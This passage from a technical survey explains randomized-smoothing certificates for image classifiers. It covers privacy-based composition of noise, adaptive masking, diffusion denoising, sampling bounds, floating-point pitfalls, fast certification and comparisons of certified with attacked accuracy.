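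Earlier methods kept σ constant around an image in other ways. Two divided the space of images into regions while the system was running and stored a noise level for each, so the result for an image could depend on which images came before it. Another tried several noise levels and kept the largest one that gave a certificate, which is often more noise than necessary.

Compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise, the two-stage system improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% in relative terms at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet the gains were 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The extra stage adds about 60% to the computation for each prediction.

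## Can noise added at several layers or steps be counted together?

The two-stage system of Sun and colleagues passes on only the chosen noise level, which can't change within the first stage's certified radius. If a network passes on more information, such as the first noisy image or a mask computed from it, that information isn't fixed in the same way. The second step then adds a second noisy view of the image to what the first provided, and the two together reveal more about the image than one would.

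Suppose a network receives two copies of the same image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Averaging them leaves noise of only σ/√2, so a radius computed for σ could be 1.41 times too large. With 100 copies it could be ten times too large. Post-processing doesn't help here, because it covers only steps that work from the noisy output alone. (The thousands of runs behind a smoothed classifier's vote don't cause this problem. Each run reads one noisy copy, and the radius depends on the label probabilities of a single run.)

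Adding noise at a later layer doesn't weaken the guarantee if that layer has no new access to the image, because the post-processing property also holds for random layers.

### Divergences add across steps

When a later step does return to the image, the guarantees of the steps have to be composed. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves that Rényi divergences of the same order simply add. Let the first step output m₁ and the second output m₂, where the second step may use m₁ in any way. Write p₁ and p₂ for their densities on the attacked image and q₁ and q₂ for those on the clean one, with p₂ and q₂ taken for a given m₁. The integral in the divergence of the pair is

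∫ p₁^λ q₁^(1−λ) · [ ∫ p₂^λ q₂^(1−λ) dm₂ ] dm₁.

If the second step has divergence at most ρ₂ for every possible m₁, the bracket is at most e^((λ−1)ρ₂). The remaining integral, for the first step, is at most e^((λ−1)ρ₁). Taking the logarithm of the product and dividing by λ − 1 gives a total divergence of at most ρ₁ + ρ₂.

For two Gaussian views of an image with the same σ, the Rényi divergences add up to λr²/σ². One view with noise σ/√2 has the same divergence, so the rule agrees with the averaging example. But even for a single step, Rényi certificates give a smaller radius than the tight one, and composition doesn't fix that.

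The problem is worse for the (ε, δ) form of privacy, because the basic rule adds the ε's and adds the δ's, and no single pair describes the combined guarantee accurately. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give an example with ten steps, each with ε = 0.316 and δ = 0. For all ten together, the best pair with δ = 0.001 has ε = 2.89, which would allow an event's probability to rise from 0.05 to 0.90. The probability can actually rise to only about 0.26.

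### The whole trade-off curve

Dong and colleagues avoid the loss by keeping a curve instead of a pair of numbers. An observer sees the noisy output and guesses whether the input was x or x′. A false alarm is answering x′ when the input was x, and a missed detection is answering x when the input was x′. For each false-alarm rate α, let f(α) be a lower limit on the missed-detection rate of every possible test. A computation is f-differentially private if this limit holds for every pair of inputs at most r apart. The highest possible curve is f(α) = 1 − α, where the output doesn't help the observer tell the two inputs apart.

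For Gaussian noise the exact curve is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ), with μ = s/σ.

Here μ is the shift measured in standard deviations. At μ = 1, an observer with a 5% false alarm rate misses at least 74% of attacks. At μ = 3, both error rates can be as low as 7%.

Two Gaussian steps give the observer two measurements, shifted by μ₁ and μ₂ standard deviations. Rotating the axes so that one of them points along the combined shift turns this into a single measurement with

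μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

The second step may depend on the output of the first, as long as its shift is at most μ₂ standard deviations for every possible output of the first. Other kinds of noise have different curves, but the combined curve for many small steps approaches a Gaussian one. The curve for the ten steps with ε = 0.316 is within 0.013 of the curve for μ = 1.

Keeping the curve loses no information about how well the two distributions can be told apart. Blackwell's theorem from the 1950s shows that if one pair of distributions has a lower curve than another, some random processing turns the first pair into the second. Any measure of distance that obeys the data-processing inequality must therefore rate the first pair at least as far apart as the second. Rényi divergences obey the inequality, but the divergence of a single order can rate one pair as further apart than another even when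 no processing turns the first into the second.

The step from this curve to a certificate is short. Lyu and colleagues treat the network's own answer as the observer's test.

1. Let the test answer x′ whenever the network returns the rival label. Its false-alarm rate is p₂, so on x′ the rival's probability is at most 1 − f(p₂).

2. Let another test answer x′ whenever the network returns anything but the top label. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p₁, so on x′ the top label keeps a probability of at least f(1 − p₁).

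3. The prediction is safe if f(1 − p₁) exceeds 1 − f(p₂). With the Gaussian curve and μ = r/σ, this condition becomes Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ.

Cohen and colleagues derived the same condition from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so the privacy argument gives the same radius. A test can also return a number between 0 and 1, so the proof works for average scores as well as label probabilities.

### Two looks at one image

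Lyu and colleagues wanted the curve mainly for its composition rule. If step i adds noise σᵢ to a view of the image with sensitivity 1, the whole system has the certified radius of a single step with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₖ².

The best weighted average of k independent noisy copies has this same σ. Letting later steps depend on earlier outputs therefore weakens the guarantee no more than the extra copies alone would.

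Adaptive Randomized Smoothing uses two steps against infinity-norm attacks. The first adds noise σ₁ to the image. A small network then uses the noisy image to compute a mask w, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise. The classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

The gain comes from the second step, which adds less noise when the mask removes more of the image. An attacker who changes each of the d colour values by at most r can move the masked image by no more than r‖w‖₂. The system therefore sets the standard deviation of the noise to σ₂‖w‖₂/√d, which keeps μ₂ at r√d/σ₂ for every mask.

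For example, with σ = 0.5, splitting the budget equally gives σ₁ = σ₂ = 0.71. Suppose the image is 96 × 96 pixels, with a 32 × 32 picture somewhere on an irrelevant background, and the mask keeps exactly the picture. The mask then keeps one ninth of the values, so the second step's noise is 0.71/3 = 0.24. Averaging in the first copy lowers the noise on the picture to 0.22, compared with 0.5 under ordinary smoothing. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both methods give a certified radius of 0.0039, or about one step out of 255.

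Spending less on the first step would help further if the mask stayed perfect. With σ₁ = 1, σ₂ falls to 0.58 and the noise on the picture to 0.19. But a noisier first copy makes it harder to find the right mask, and Lyu and colleagues used the equal split throughout. (Their printed weights for the average omit the factor 1/d in the second step's noise variance. The certificate holds either way, because averaging is post-processing.)

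*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) stresses that a certificate requires the same noise distribution for the clean and attacked images. Composition meets this requirement one step at a time. For any given first output, the mask and the second noise level are the same for both images, and μ₁ already accounts for how much an attack can change the probability of each first output. The voting method of Sun and colleagues avoids splitting the budget, but it needs one option from a short list to win the vote, and a mask with thousands of weights is unlikely to come out the same twice.

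### Where masking helps

Lyu and colleagues created test images with a lot of irrelevant background by placing CIFAR-10 pictures at random along the edges of larger photographs. The table gives accuracy at σ = 1 without an attack.

| Width of image | Ordinary smoothing | Fixed mask | Adaptive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no background) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 49.3% |
| 48 | 42.5% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 41.3% | 40.0% | 50.4% |
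| 96 | 33.8% | 36.9% | 56.3% |

The figures come from 200 test images and three training runs, so chance could explain the gap of about one point in the first row but not the 22-point gap in the last. Accuracy with the adaptive mask rises with image size because background fills a larger share of larger images. Masking gives the classifier a clearer picture at the same radius, but the infinity-norm radius for a given confidence still shrinks like 1/√d, so it is three times smaller at width 96 than at width 32.

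The task was to tell from photographs of faces whether the mouth was slightly open. Random cropping moved the mouth around, so a fixed mask was trained to keep nearly the whole image. At σ = 0.5, the adaptive mask raised accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an infinity-norm radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3%. Certified accuracy can improve much more than accuracy because clearer images also make the correct predictions more confident.

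Certified accuracy improved much less on ordinary ImageNet photographs, rising from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001 with σ = 0.5, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at a radius of 0.005 with σ = 1. These photographs have no single small region that a mask can safely isolate. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image also took 26 seconds instead of 12.

The mask does not reduce the noise needed against 2-norm attacks, because an attacker can put the whole perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps. The masked image then changes by the full r.

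### Many steps through a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. Some smoothing defences use such a model to clean the noisy image before classifying it. The cleaning is post-processing, even if it takes many random steps, as long as no step uses the original image again.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the original image at each step. The model estimates the finished image, and the system replaces that estimate with a blend that is 80% or 90% original image and the rest estimate. The model then adds fresh Gaussian noise, as diffusion models do anyway, so each step is another noisy observation of the original image, with its own μ.

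The model sets the amount of noise for each pixel based on what it has produced so far, so nobody knows the μ's in advance. A privacy filter handles this by keeping a running total of μ² and cutting off access to the image once the budget runs out. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) proves that this rule is valid for Rényi divergences if the total budget is fixed beforehand, and later work extended it to the Gaussian curve. The rule can fail for other curves. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) studies when it is valid, and one such case is when the steps' curves are all repeated compositions of the same basic curve.

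In the diffusion system, every pixel has a budget of 1/σ² for each squared unit of attack. Shpilevskiy and colleagues combine the pixels using *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023), which covers private computations that run side by side. A direct sum seems to be enough, because the noises on different pixels are independent conditional on everything so far, so the squared μ's add across pixels as well as steps. If the attack changes pixel i by rᵢ, the total is at most ∑ rᵢ²/σ² = r²/σ², which gives the usual certified radius for noise σ.

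The table compares the system with two others on ImageNet, giving the share of images that each of the three classified correctly with a certificate of any size. One of the others cleans a single noisy copy in one step. The other, DensePure, cleans it in several random steps and takes a vote over five repetitions.

| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step cleaning | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
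| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided steps, then one-step cleaning | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% |
| Guided steps, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

At σ = 1.5, the method in the last row leads DensePure by three of the 250 test images and one-step cleaning by 21. Guidance produces sharper pictures than one-step cleaning, but the model fills in some of the detail itself and may turn a blurry dog into a detailed cat.

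The printed algorithm also sets each pixel's budget to 1/σ, but the proof requires 1/σ². The two are equal at σ = 1. At σ = 2 the printed budget is twice the correct one, which would make the claimed radii 1.41 times too large. If the experiments used the printed value, they allowed too many looks at the noise levels where the method does best.

Composition can also combine noise added at prediction time with randomness in training. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies predictions against an attacker who alters both some training examples and the test image. According to the paper, the rule for combining curves is exact but hard to compute for steps of different kinds, so its method instead records the smallest δ for every ε, which carries the same information as the curve, and combines these records numerically.

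One of its cases has a simple formula. Split the training set into N parts, train a model on each, and answer with a model picked at random. Changing R training examples affects at most R of the models, so if the noise at prediction time has parameter δ for some ε, the whole system has

R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ.

With 100 parts, ten altered examples and an image attack of 0.5σ, the value at ε = 0 rises from 0.20 to 0.28, so the top label needs a lead of 0.56 instead of 0.39. The method also certifies models from private training, but this requires training many of them to estimate the label probabilities.

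### Noise in every layer

Designs with noise throughout the network are older than the certificates, and the evidence for their robustness comes from failed attacks. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) puts a noise layer before every convolution. Rakin, He and Fan's *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) adds Gaussian noise to the activations or weights of each layer and learns its strength during adversarial training.

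If only the first noisy layer takes the image as input, a network with noise at several layers has the guarantee of its first noise, by post-processing. Proving that the later noise helps requires a bound on how much the layers in between can enlarge a difference between their inputs. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) gives the argument for algorithms that alternate noise with steps that never increase distances. The paper applies it to private training and shows that hiding the intermediate results greatly improves the guarantee. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) extends the argument to trade-off curves.

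Take k layers of sensitivity at most 1, with Gaussian noise σ after each. The clean and attacked features start at most r apart. The proof moves the attacked features a distance r/k towards the clean ones just before each addition of noise, so that after k layers no difference remains. The fresh noise hides each move at a cost of μ = r/(kσ), and by the square-root rule the k costs combine to

μ = r/(σ√k).

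With ten layers, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the first noise alone gives μ = 2 and limits the total variation distance to 0.68. All ten noises together give μ = 0.63 and lower the limit to 0.25, but the added noise also reduces accuracy. If the layers merely copied their input, the ten noises would add up to a single noise with σ = 0.79, which gives the same guarantee and the same loss of accuracy.

The benefit nearly vanishes when layers amplify differences. If every layer has sensitivity 2, the same argument gives μ = 1.73r/σ however many layers follow, compared with 2r/σ from the first noise alone. Later noise helps little because the difference has already grown too large for it to mask. The orthogonal layers of Zeng and colleagues would meet the stricter condition, but ordinary networks don't.

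Noise that adds almost nothing to the proof can still improve measured robustness. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that high measured robustness required noise in all layers. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) shapes the noise in intermediate layers to match how altered images change the activations there, so the noise is strongest in the directions in which those images push the activations. Because a guarantee depends on the attacker's best direction, the same shaping could make a certificate smaller.

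## How is a certificate computed in practice, and how far can it be trusted?

Nobody can compute a real network's label probabilities exactly, so a program runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and estimates the probabilities from how often it gives each label.

### From counts to a radius

Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.

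2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.

3. Turn the count into a lower bound on the candidate's true probability. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the probability at which a count this high would have a chance of only α. Cohen and colleagues use α = 0.001.

4. If the bound exceeds ½, return the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the winner of the first count may lead partly by chance. A wrong candidate does little harm, since it will rarely get more than half of the 100,000 draws. The procedure assumes that the runner-up has all the remaining probability rather than estimating its share, which makes the radius smaller than necessary when several labels split the remainder.

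If the candidate class wins 90,000 of the 100,000 draws, the lower bound on its probability is 0.897 and the certified radius is 1.26σ. The radius would be 1.28σ if the probability were known to be 0.9.

PixelDP averages scores instead of counting labels, so it can't use Clopper–Pearson, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. Lecuyer and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent numbers between 0 and 1. With n draws and K labels, it puts every true average within

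√(ln(2K/α) / (2n))

of its estimate, except with probability α. The factor K comes from a union bound, which adds up the chances of error for the separate labels. With 300 draws, ten labels and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.10, so measured averages of 0.9 and 0.1 enter the robustness condition as 0.8 and 0.2. With 1,000 labels the margin is 0.13.

Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how little a proportion near 1 varies from sample to sample. If all 100,000 draws agree, its one-sided version for a single label gives a bound of 0.9941 and a radius of 2.52σ, while Clopper–Pearson gives 0.99993 and 3.81σ.

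### The ceiling on the radius

If a label has probability α^(1/n), all n draws return it with probability α. When all n draws agree, α^(1/n) is therefore the best available lower bound on the label's probability, and no certificate from n draws can exceed σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). This ceiling applies even to a network that always returns the same label, whose true radius is infinite. The table uses α = 0.001.

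| Draws | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| Unlimited | ∞ | 1.28σ |

More noise samples mainly enlarge the certified radius for the most confident predictions, and even there each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ needs roughly 100,000 samples, but their formula gives about 218,000.

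The ceiling on the certified radius explains why certified accuracy suddenly drops to zero at some radius. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws, the ceiling is 0.95. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) certified 47% of 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 with this noise level, and none at 1.0.

Requiring greater confidence only slightly reduces the largest radius that can be certified. With 100,000 draws, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers that maximum from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

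### Certain theorem, uncertain estimate

The certificate is certain to hold if the lower bound on the probability is correct, and that bound is wrong with probability at most α. Certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 should therefore produce at most ten false certificates on average. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that an attacker can improve these odds only by submitting the same image many times or by controlling the random numbers.

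The statistics also require the runs of the network to be independent. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a network whose certificates would be worthless because it returns one label for its first million calls and another from then on.

A certificate describes an ideal smoothed classifier with exact probabilities, but a deployed system has to estimate which label is most likely under noise. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure classifies noisy copies of the input, counts each resulting label as a vote, and abstains if the lead could be due to chance. The parameter α limits the probability of returning a label that differs from the ideal classifier's. When α = 0.001 and two labels share 100 votes, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

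An attacker can exploit this without breaking the certificate. A perturbation just inside the certified radius might push the top label's probability down to 0.51. The ideal classifier would still answer correctly, but the real one would usually abstain. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label's probability stays well above ½. For instance, guaranteeing a probability of 0.75 instead of ½ reduces the certified radius by 0.67σ, and 100 draws would then produce an answer about 97% of the time.

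### When rounding breaks a certificate

The theorem is about real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of every addition. Voráček and Hein illustrate this with a toy eight-bit format. Adding −4.5 to 6.5 gives 2, and adding the next available number, −4.25, gives 2.25. The format can also represent 2.125, but no noise added to 6.5 produces it, so anyone who sees 2.125 knows that the original value was not 6.5.

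The same thing happens in the 32-bit format that most networks use. Voráček and Hein built a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back and checks whether the result is unchanged. The check almost always succeeds if the original pixel was 210/255, but only 46% of the time if it was 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the usual procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255 with Hoeffding's inequality, or 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson. But the label changes at a pixel value of 0, which is only 0.82 away.

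Certificates from noise rely on overlap between the noisy versions of two images, but rounding can remove almost all of it because small differences add up over a whole image. For most pixel values, there is another value within two steps out of 255 such that at least 1% of the noisy versions of the first could not have come from the second. Over the 1,536 values in half of a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that every noisy value could have come from either original is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

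Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Standard smoothing certified it as 100% accurate at radius 3 on 1,000 test images, yet every image had an adversarial example within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could pass a robustness test this way if it knew the test images.

In their repair, the network first rounds each noisy pixel to a whole number of steps. The theorem still holds because rounding is post-processing. The program then draws the rounded value directly, instead of adding noise and rounding the result. It computes the probability of each possible value to high precision in advance and uses random 64-bit integers to choose among them. The chance that any of 100,000 noisy ImageNet pictures contains a wrongly drawn pixel is below 4 in a million, and the program can detect the doubtful draws and count them against the certificate.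 The repaired procedure correctly certifies a radius of 0.6 for the one-pixel classifier.

The repair changes little on ordinary networks. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.0% with it and 60.2% without. Certification took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when all images shared one set of noise draws. Drawing fresh noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. With shared noise, each certificate is still valid at the chosen confidence, but only if the image was chosen without knowledge of the noise.

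Rounding can also make the computed radius wrong. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples just inside the certified radii of several methods. For linear classifiers, a one-line formula gives the exact radius, so the attack should never succeed. It succeeded on about half of random linear classifiers when the researchers measured the perturbation's length with ordinary software, and on about 5% when they used a guaranteed upper limit on the length. Against a standard verifier for a small digit-recognition network, it succeeded on 15.8% of the attacked images when ordinary software measured the length.

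Many of these violations are tiny, and one was in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not a sound fix, because the error grows with the number and size of the values involved. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. Reporting the lower limit of the radius reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

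For smoothing, intervals can account for rounding errors in the final formula but not in the noisy image. Accounting for those in the image would require a bound on how much tiny changes affect the network's output, and Voráček and Hein estimate that multiplying layer sensitivities gives a bound of at least 10³⁰ for typical networks. Jin and colleagues also report attacks on smoothing certificates with a success rate of up to 21%. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They suspect that some of the successes were due to chance in the sampling, because the attack tried many candidates and accepted a bare majority vote as proof that the label had changed.

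The evidence suggests that rounding errors are a minor problem for a developer who trains a network honestly, but a regulator who receives a certificate from someone else has more reason to insist on a fix for them.

### Making the network accurate under noise

A network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones, which look nothing like them in high dimensions, and so gets no useful certificate. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at σ = 0.5 in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Without noise in training, ordinary smoothing classified and certified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 images at any radius above zero, compared with 63.4% when training included noise. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

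Noise training is the simplest remedy. At every step, the trainer adds fresh noise to each image and teaches the network the correct label. This barely slows training, and in PixelDP it raised the time per step from 0.65 to at most 0.66 seconds. Adversarial training is slower because it has to run an attack at each step. But a network trained with noise works best at one noise level and loses accuracy on clean images.

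Stability training, which Li and colleagues used for their certified networks, instead penalises the network when its outputs on a clean image and a noisy copy differ. The penalty needs no labels, but a network can avoid it by being consistently wrong, so training also needs an ordinary loss on labelled images. A related method, Consistency, rewards stable outputs near each image while keeping them far from an even split between labels. Other methods target the certificate more directly. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and MACER maximises the certified radius itself.

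A third approach puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The certificate still holds because denoising is post-processing. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trace how this idea developed in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). The first version used a denoiser trained for the purpose. It worked better when trained to make the classifier's answers on denoised images match those on clean images than when trained to match the pixels.

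A later version used an existing diffusion model and so needed no training at all. It chooses the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ, rescales the noisy image to suit and asks the model to estimate all the noise at once. Removing the noise over many steps would take longer and let errors build up. The denoised image is

x + σ · (true noise − estimated noise),

with both noises measured in units of σ. Any error in the estimate thus reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. At high noise levels the denoised pictures no longer resemble the ones that the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier. They search for noise that confuses it most after denoising and train it on the results, which they report improves certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

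The choice between noise training and a diffusion denoiser depends partly on what is already available. Noise training suits a developer who controls the training and wants predictions that take little compute. A diffusion denoiser lets someone certify an already trained classifier at several noise levels. With the help of extra training data, it also beat plain noise training in the figures that Zhong and Tandon collected. But a large diffusion model has to run once for every noisy copy of the input.

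### What a certificate costs

In 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues found that about 300 draws were enough to certify a typical prediction, which took 0.42 seconds instead of 0.01. For a label without a certificate, 25 draws were enough and took three times as long as usual. The tight radius formula made more draws worthwhile. With the standard Gaussian formula, PixelDP could never certify a radius above 0.57σ, while the tight formula already allows 2σ with 300 draws at α = 0.001. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image.

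Some faster methods use fewer draws and keep the guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) describes three ways to do this: stopping once the radius has settled, giving easy images a smaller budget, and reusing results between related classifiers. Early stopping can use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the program can stop at any time. With an ordinary confidence bound, a program that checks after every draw and stops at a favourable result has many chances to be wrong.

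The other methods replace most or all of the noisy runs with a step that needs less computation. The table gives the times that Lin and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Seconds per image | Guarantee for each image |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 draws | 9.8 | Full, at the chosen confidence |
| Confidence sequence | 1.2 | Full, at the chosen confidence |
| Second network that predicts the counts | 0.4 | None |
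| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 0.7 | Claimed, but see below |

Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once on the clean image. It uses the network's derivatives to estimate how noise would spread the final scores, and approximates the result with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It then draws 100,000 samples from this distribution and applies the usual confidence bound. On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, this cut certification time for one network from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

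Lin and colleagues' argument that the method preserves the formal guarantee has a gap. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour under noise. They prove that this difference is small when the scores vary little, but the radius doesn't allow for it. The approximation also can't count as a smoothed classifier in its own right, because it uses the clean image and so post-processing doesn't apply.

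Their own results suggest that the gap matters. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, direct counting certified 8.4% of images at radius zero and the new method certified 85.4%. Direct counting with 100,000 draws is accurate to within about a percentage point for each image, so most of the additional certificates can't be valid for the smoothed network.

Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy certificate gives a weaker guarantee, because it keeps false approvals below 5% only on average. The proxy approves an image if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold, which they set in advance by running the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. Certifying an image then takes 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000, and 50 of those 51 are used to choose the label.

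On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the proxy approved 56% of images at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for the full certificate, and its measured false-approval rate was 2.3%. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% and the full certificate 55%. An average false-approval rate of 5% can hide a much higher rate for a rare class, and the guarantee no longer holds if the clean images in use start to differ from those used to set the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which images need the full certificate.

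## How do the guarantees compare with measured attacks?

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images it would still label correctly under the best possible attack of size r in a given norm. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this number because it counts only correctly labelled images for which a proof shows that no such attack can succeed. Accuracy under an actual attack is an upper bound because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images. If a classifier has a certified accuracy of 40% and still labels 60% of images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

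A better proof raises the lower bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack reduces the upper bound. The true value is only guaranteed to lie between them if both bounds are for the same classifier, norm and attack size, and in published comparisons they often aren't.

### How the attacks search

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the allowed distance of the image. It computes the gradient of the network's loss, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step goes too far. The infinity-norm version moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

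The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation τ that works. It minimises

c · ‖τ‖₂ + g(x + τ),

where g measures how far the original label's score is ahead of its closest rival. The constant c sets the cost of a larger perturbation, and the attack finds a good value by binary search. The elastic-net attack adds a 1-norm term, which favours changing only a few colour values. Neither attack has a built-in size limit, so measuring accuracy at size r means counting only the successful perturbations no longer than r.

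Noise interferes with all three attacks, because the gradient differs from one draw to the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) replaces it with an average over n draws z₁, …, zₙ:

(1/n) · ∑ ∇L(x + τ + zᵢ).

The random part of this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with the number of draws n, so 20 draws leave about 22% of it and 80 draws leave 11%. Li and colleagues use this estimate and assume that the attacker knows σ. Pinot and colleagues note that the definition of adversarial risk allows a stronger attacker, who maximises the probability of a wrong answer rather than the average loss.

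Without expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages gradients over many draws of the noise, a randomised network can seem robust merely because the attack uses noisy gradients. Lecuyer and colleagues mention two earlier defences that were open to attack because they used randomness without matching its amount to the sensitivity of the layers before it.

### PixelDP under attack

To test PixelDP, Lecuyer and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 random test images from each dataset. They averaged gradients over 20 noise draws at each of 100 steps and repeated the search for nine values of the attack parameter c. A PGD attack with 15 draws per step and 15 random starts was slightly weaker, so they reported the Carlini–Wagner results. They also checked for signs that the attack was failing. Accuracy fell to zero when they allowed large enough perturbations, the attack did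 much better than random perturbations, and many small steps did better than one large step.

The table gives their ImageNet results for 2-norm attacks, with colour values between 0 and 1.

| Network | No attack | Certified | Attack of size 0.5 | Attack of size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.5% | none | 11% | 0% |
| PixelDP, built for size 0.1 | 68.3% | 59% at 0.09 | above 60% | 30% |
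| PixelDP, built for size 0.3 | 57.7% | 40% at 0.2 | – | above 39% |

The network built for size 0.1 labelled more than 60% of images correctly under attacks of size 0.5, over five times as large as those for which it had a 59% guarantee. It had no guarantee at size 0.5 because its noise has σ of about 0.25, and the standard privacy formula can't certify a radius above 0.57σ, or 0.145. The guarantee and the measured accuracy describe the same averaged scores under the same norm, so the network's accuracy under the best attack of size 0.5 could be anything from zero to a little over 60%.

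Part of this range comes from the proof. With the same noise, Cohen and colleagues' tight formula certifies a radius of 0.5 for any image whose top label has an average score of at least 0.976. Their own ImageNet classifier, also with σ = 0.25, had 49% certified accuracy at this radius.

Even the tight formula has to cover every network that gives the same label probabilities, including the most vulnerable one, so the certificate can be much smaller than the distance at which a particular network fails. Suppose a network labels a noisy CIFAR-10 image "cat" if it lies inside a large ball centred on the original image, and "dog" otherwise. The ball is sized so that "cat" has probability 0.9. The noise has a typical length of 55σ, and a shift of length t raises the expected squared length by t². The top label changes only when t reaches about 10σ, whatever the direction. But the certificate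 is only 1.28σ, because a network with a flat boundary could give the same probabilities and fail at that distance. A real network is unlikely to have a spherical boundary, but its boundary may well be harder to reach than the worst case.

A change that improves the guarantee can make the measured result worse. Lecuyer and colleagues replaced each run's graded scores with a 1 for the top label and a 0 for every other label. This pushed the averages further apart and allowed tighter confidence intervals, so certified accuracy rose, but accuracy under attack fell slightly.

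### Noise against adversarial training

Lecuyer and colleagues also attacked a public CIFAR-10 network that Aleksander Madry's group had trained against infinity-norm attacks. It was the leading example of adversarial training at the time. Without an attack, it and PixelDP both had an accuracy of about 87%. Under 2-norm attacks, PixelDP did as well or slightly better up to an attack size of about 1.2. Under infinity-norm attacks, PixelDP did worse. Its accuracy was 69% at size 0.01, 8 percentage points below the Madry network's, and zero at size 0.06, where the Madry network still had 22%.

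Li and colleagues compared their noisy networks with TRADES, which won a robustness competition in 2018. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The noisy networks did slightly worse under small attacks and better under large ones. Without the noise, their network was vulnerable, so the special training alone didn't explain its robustness. Li and colleagues also tested attacks they had prepared against the Madry network. These attacks don't use the noisy network's gradients, so noise in those gradients can't weaken them.

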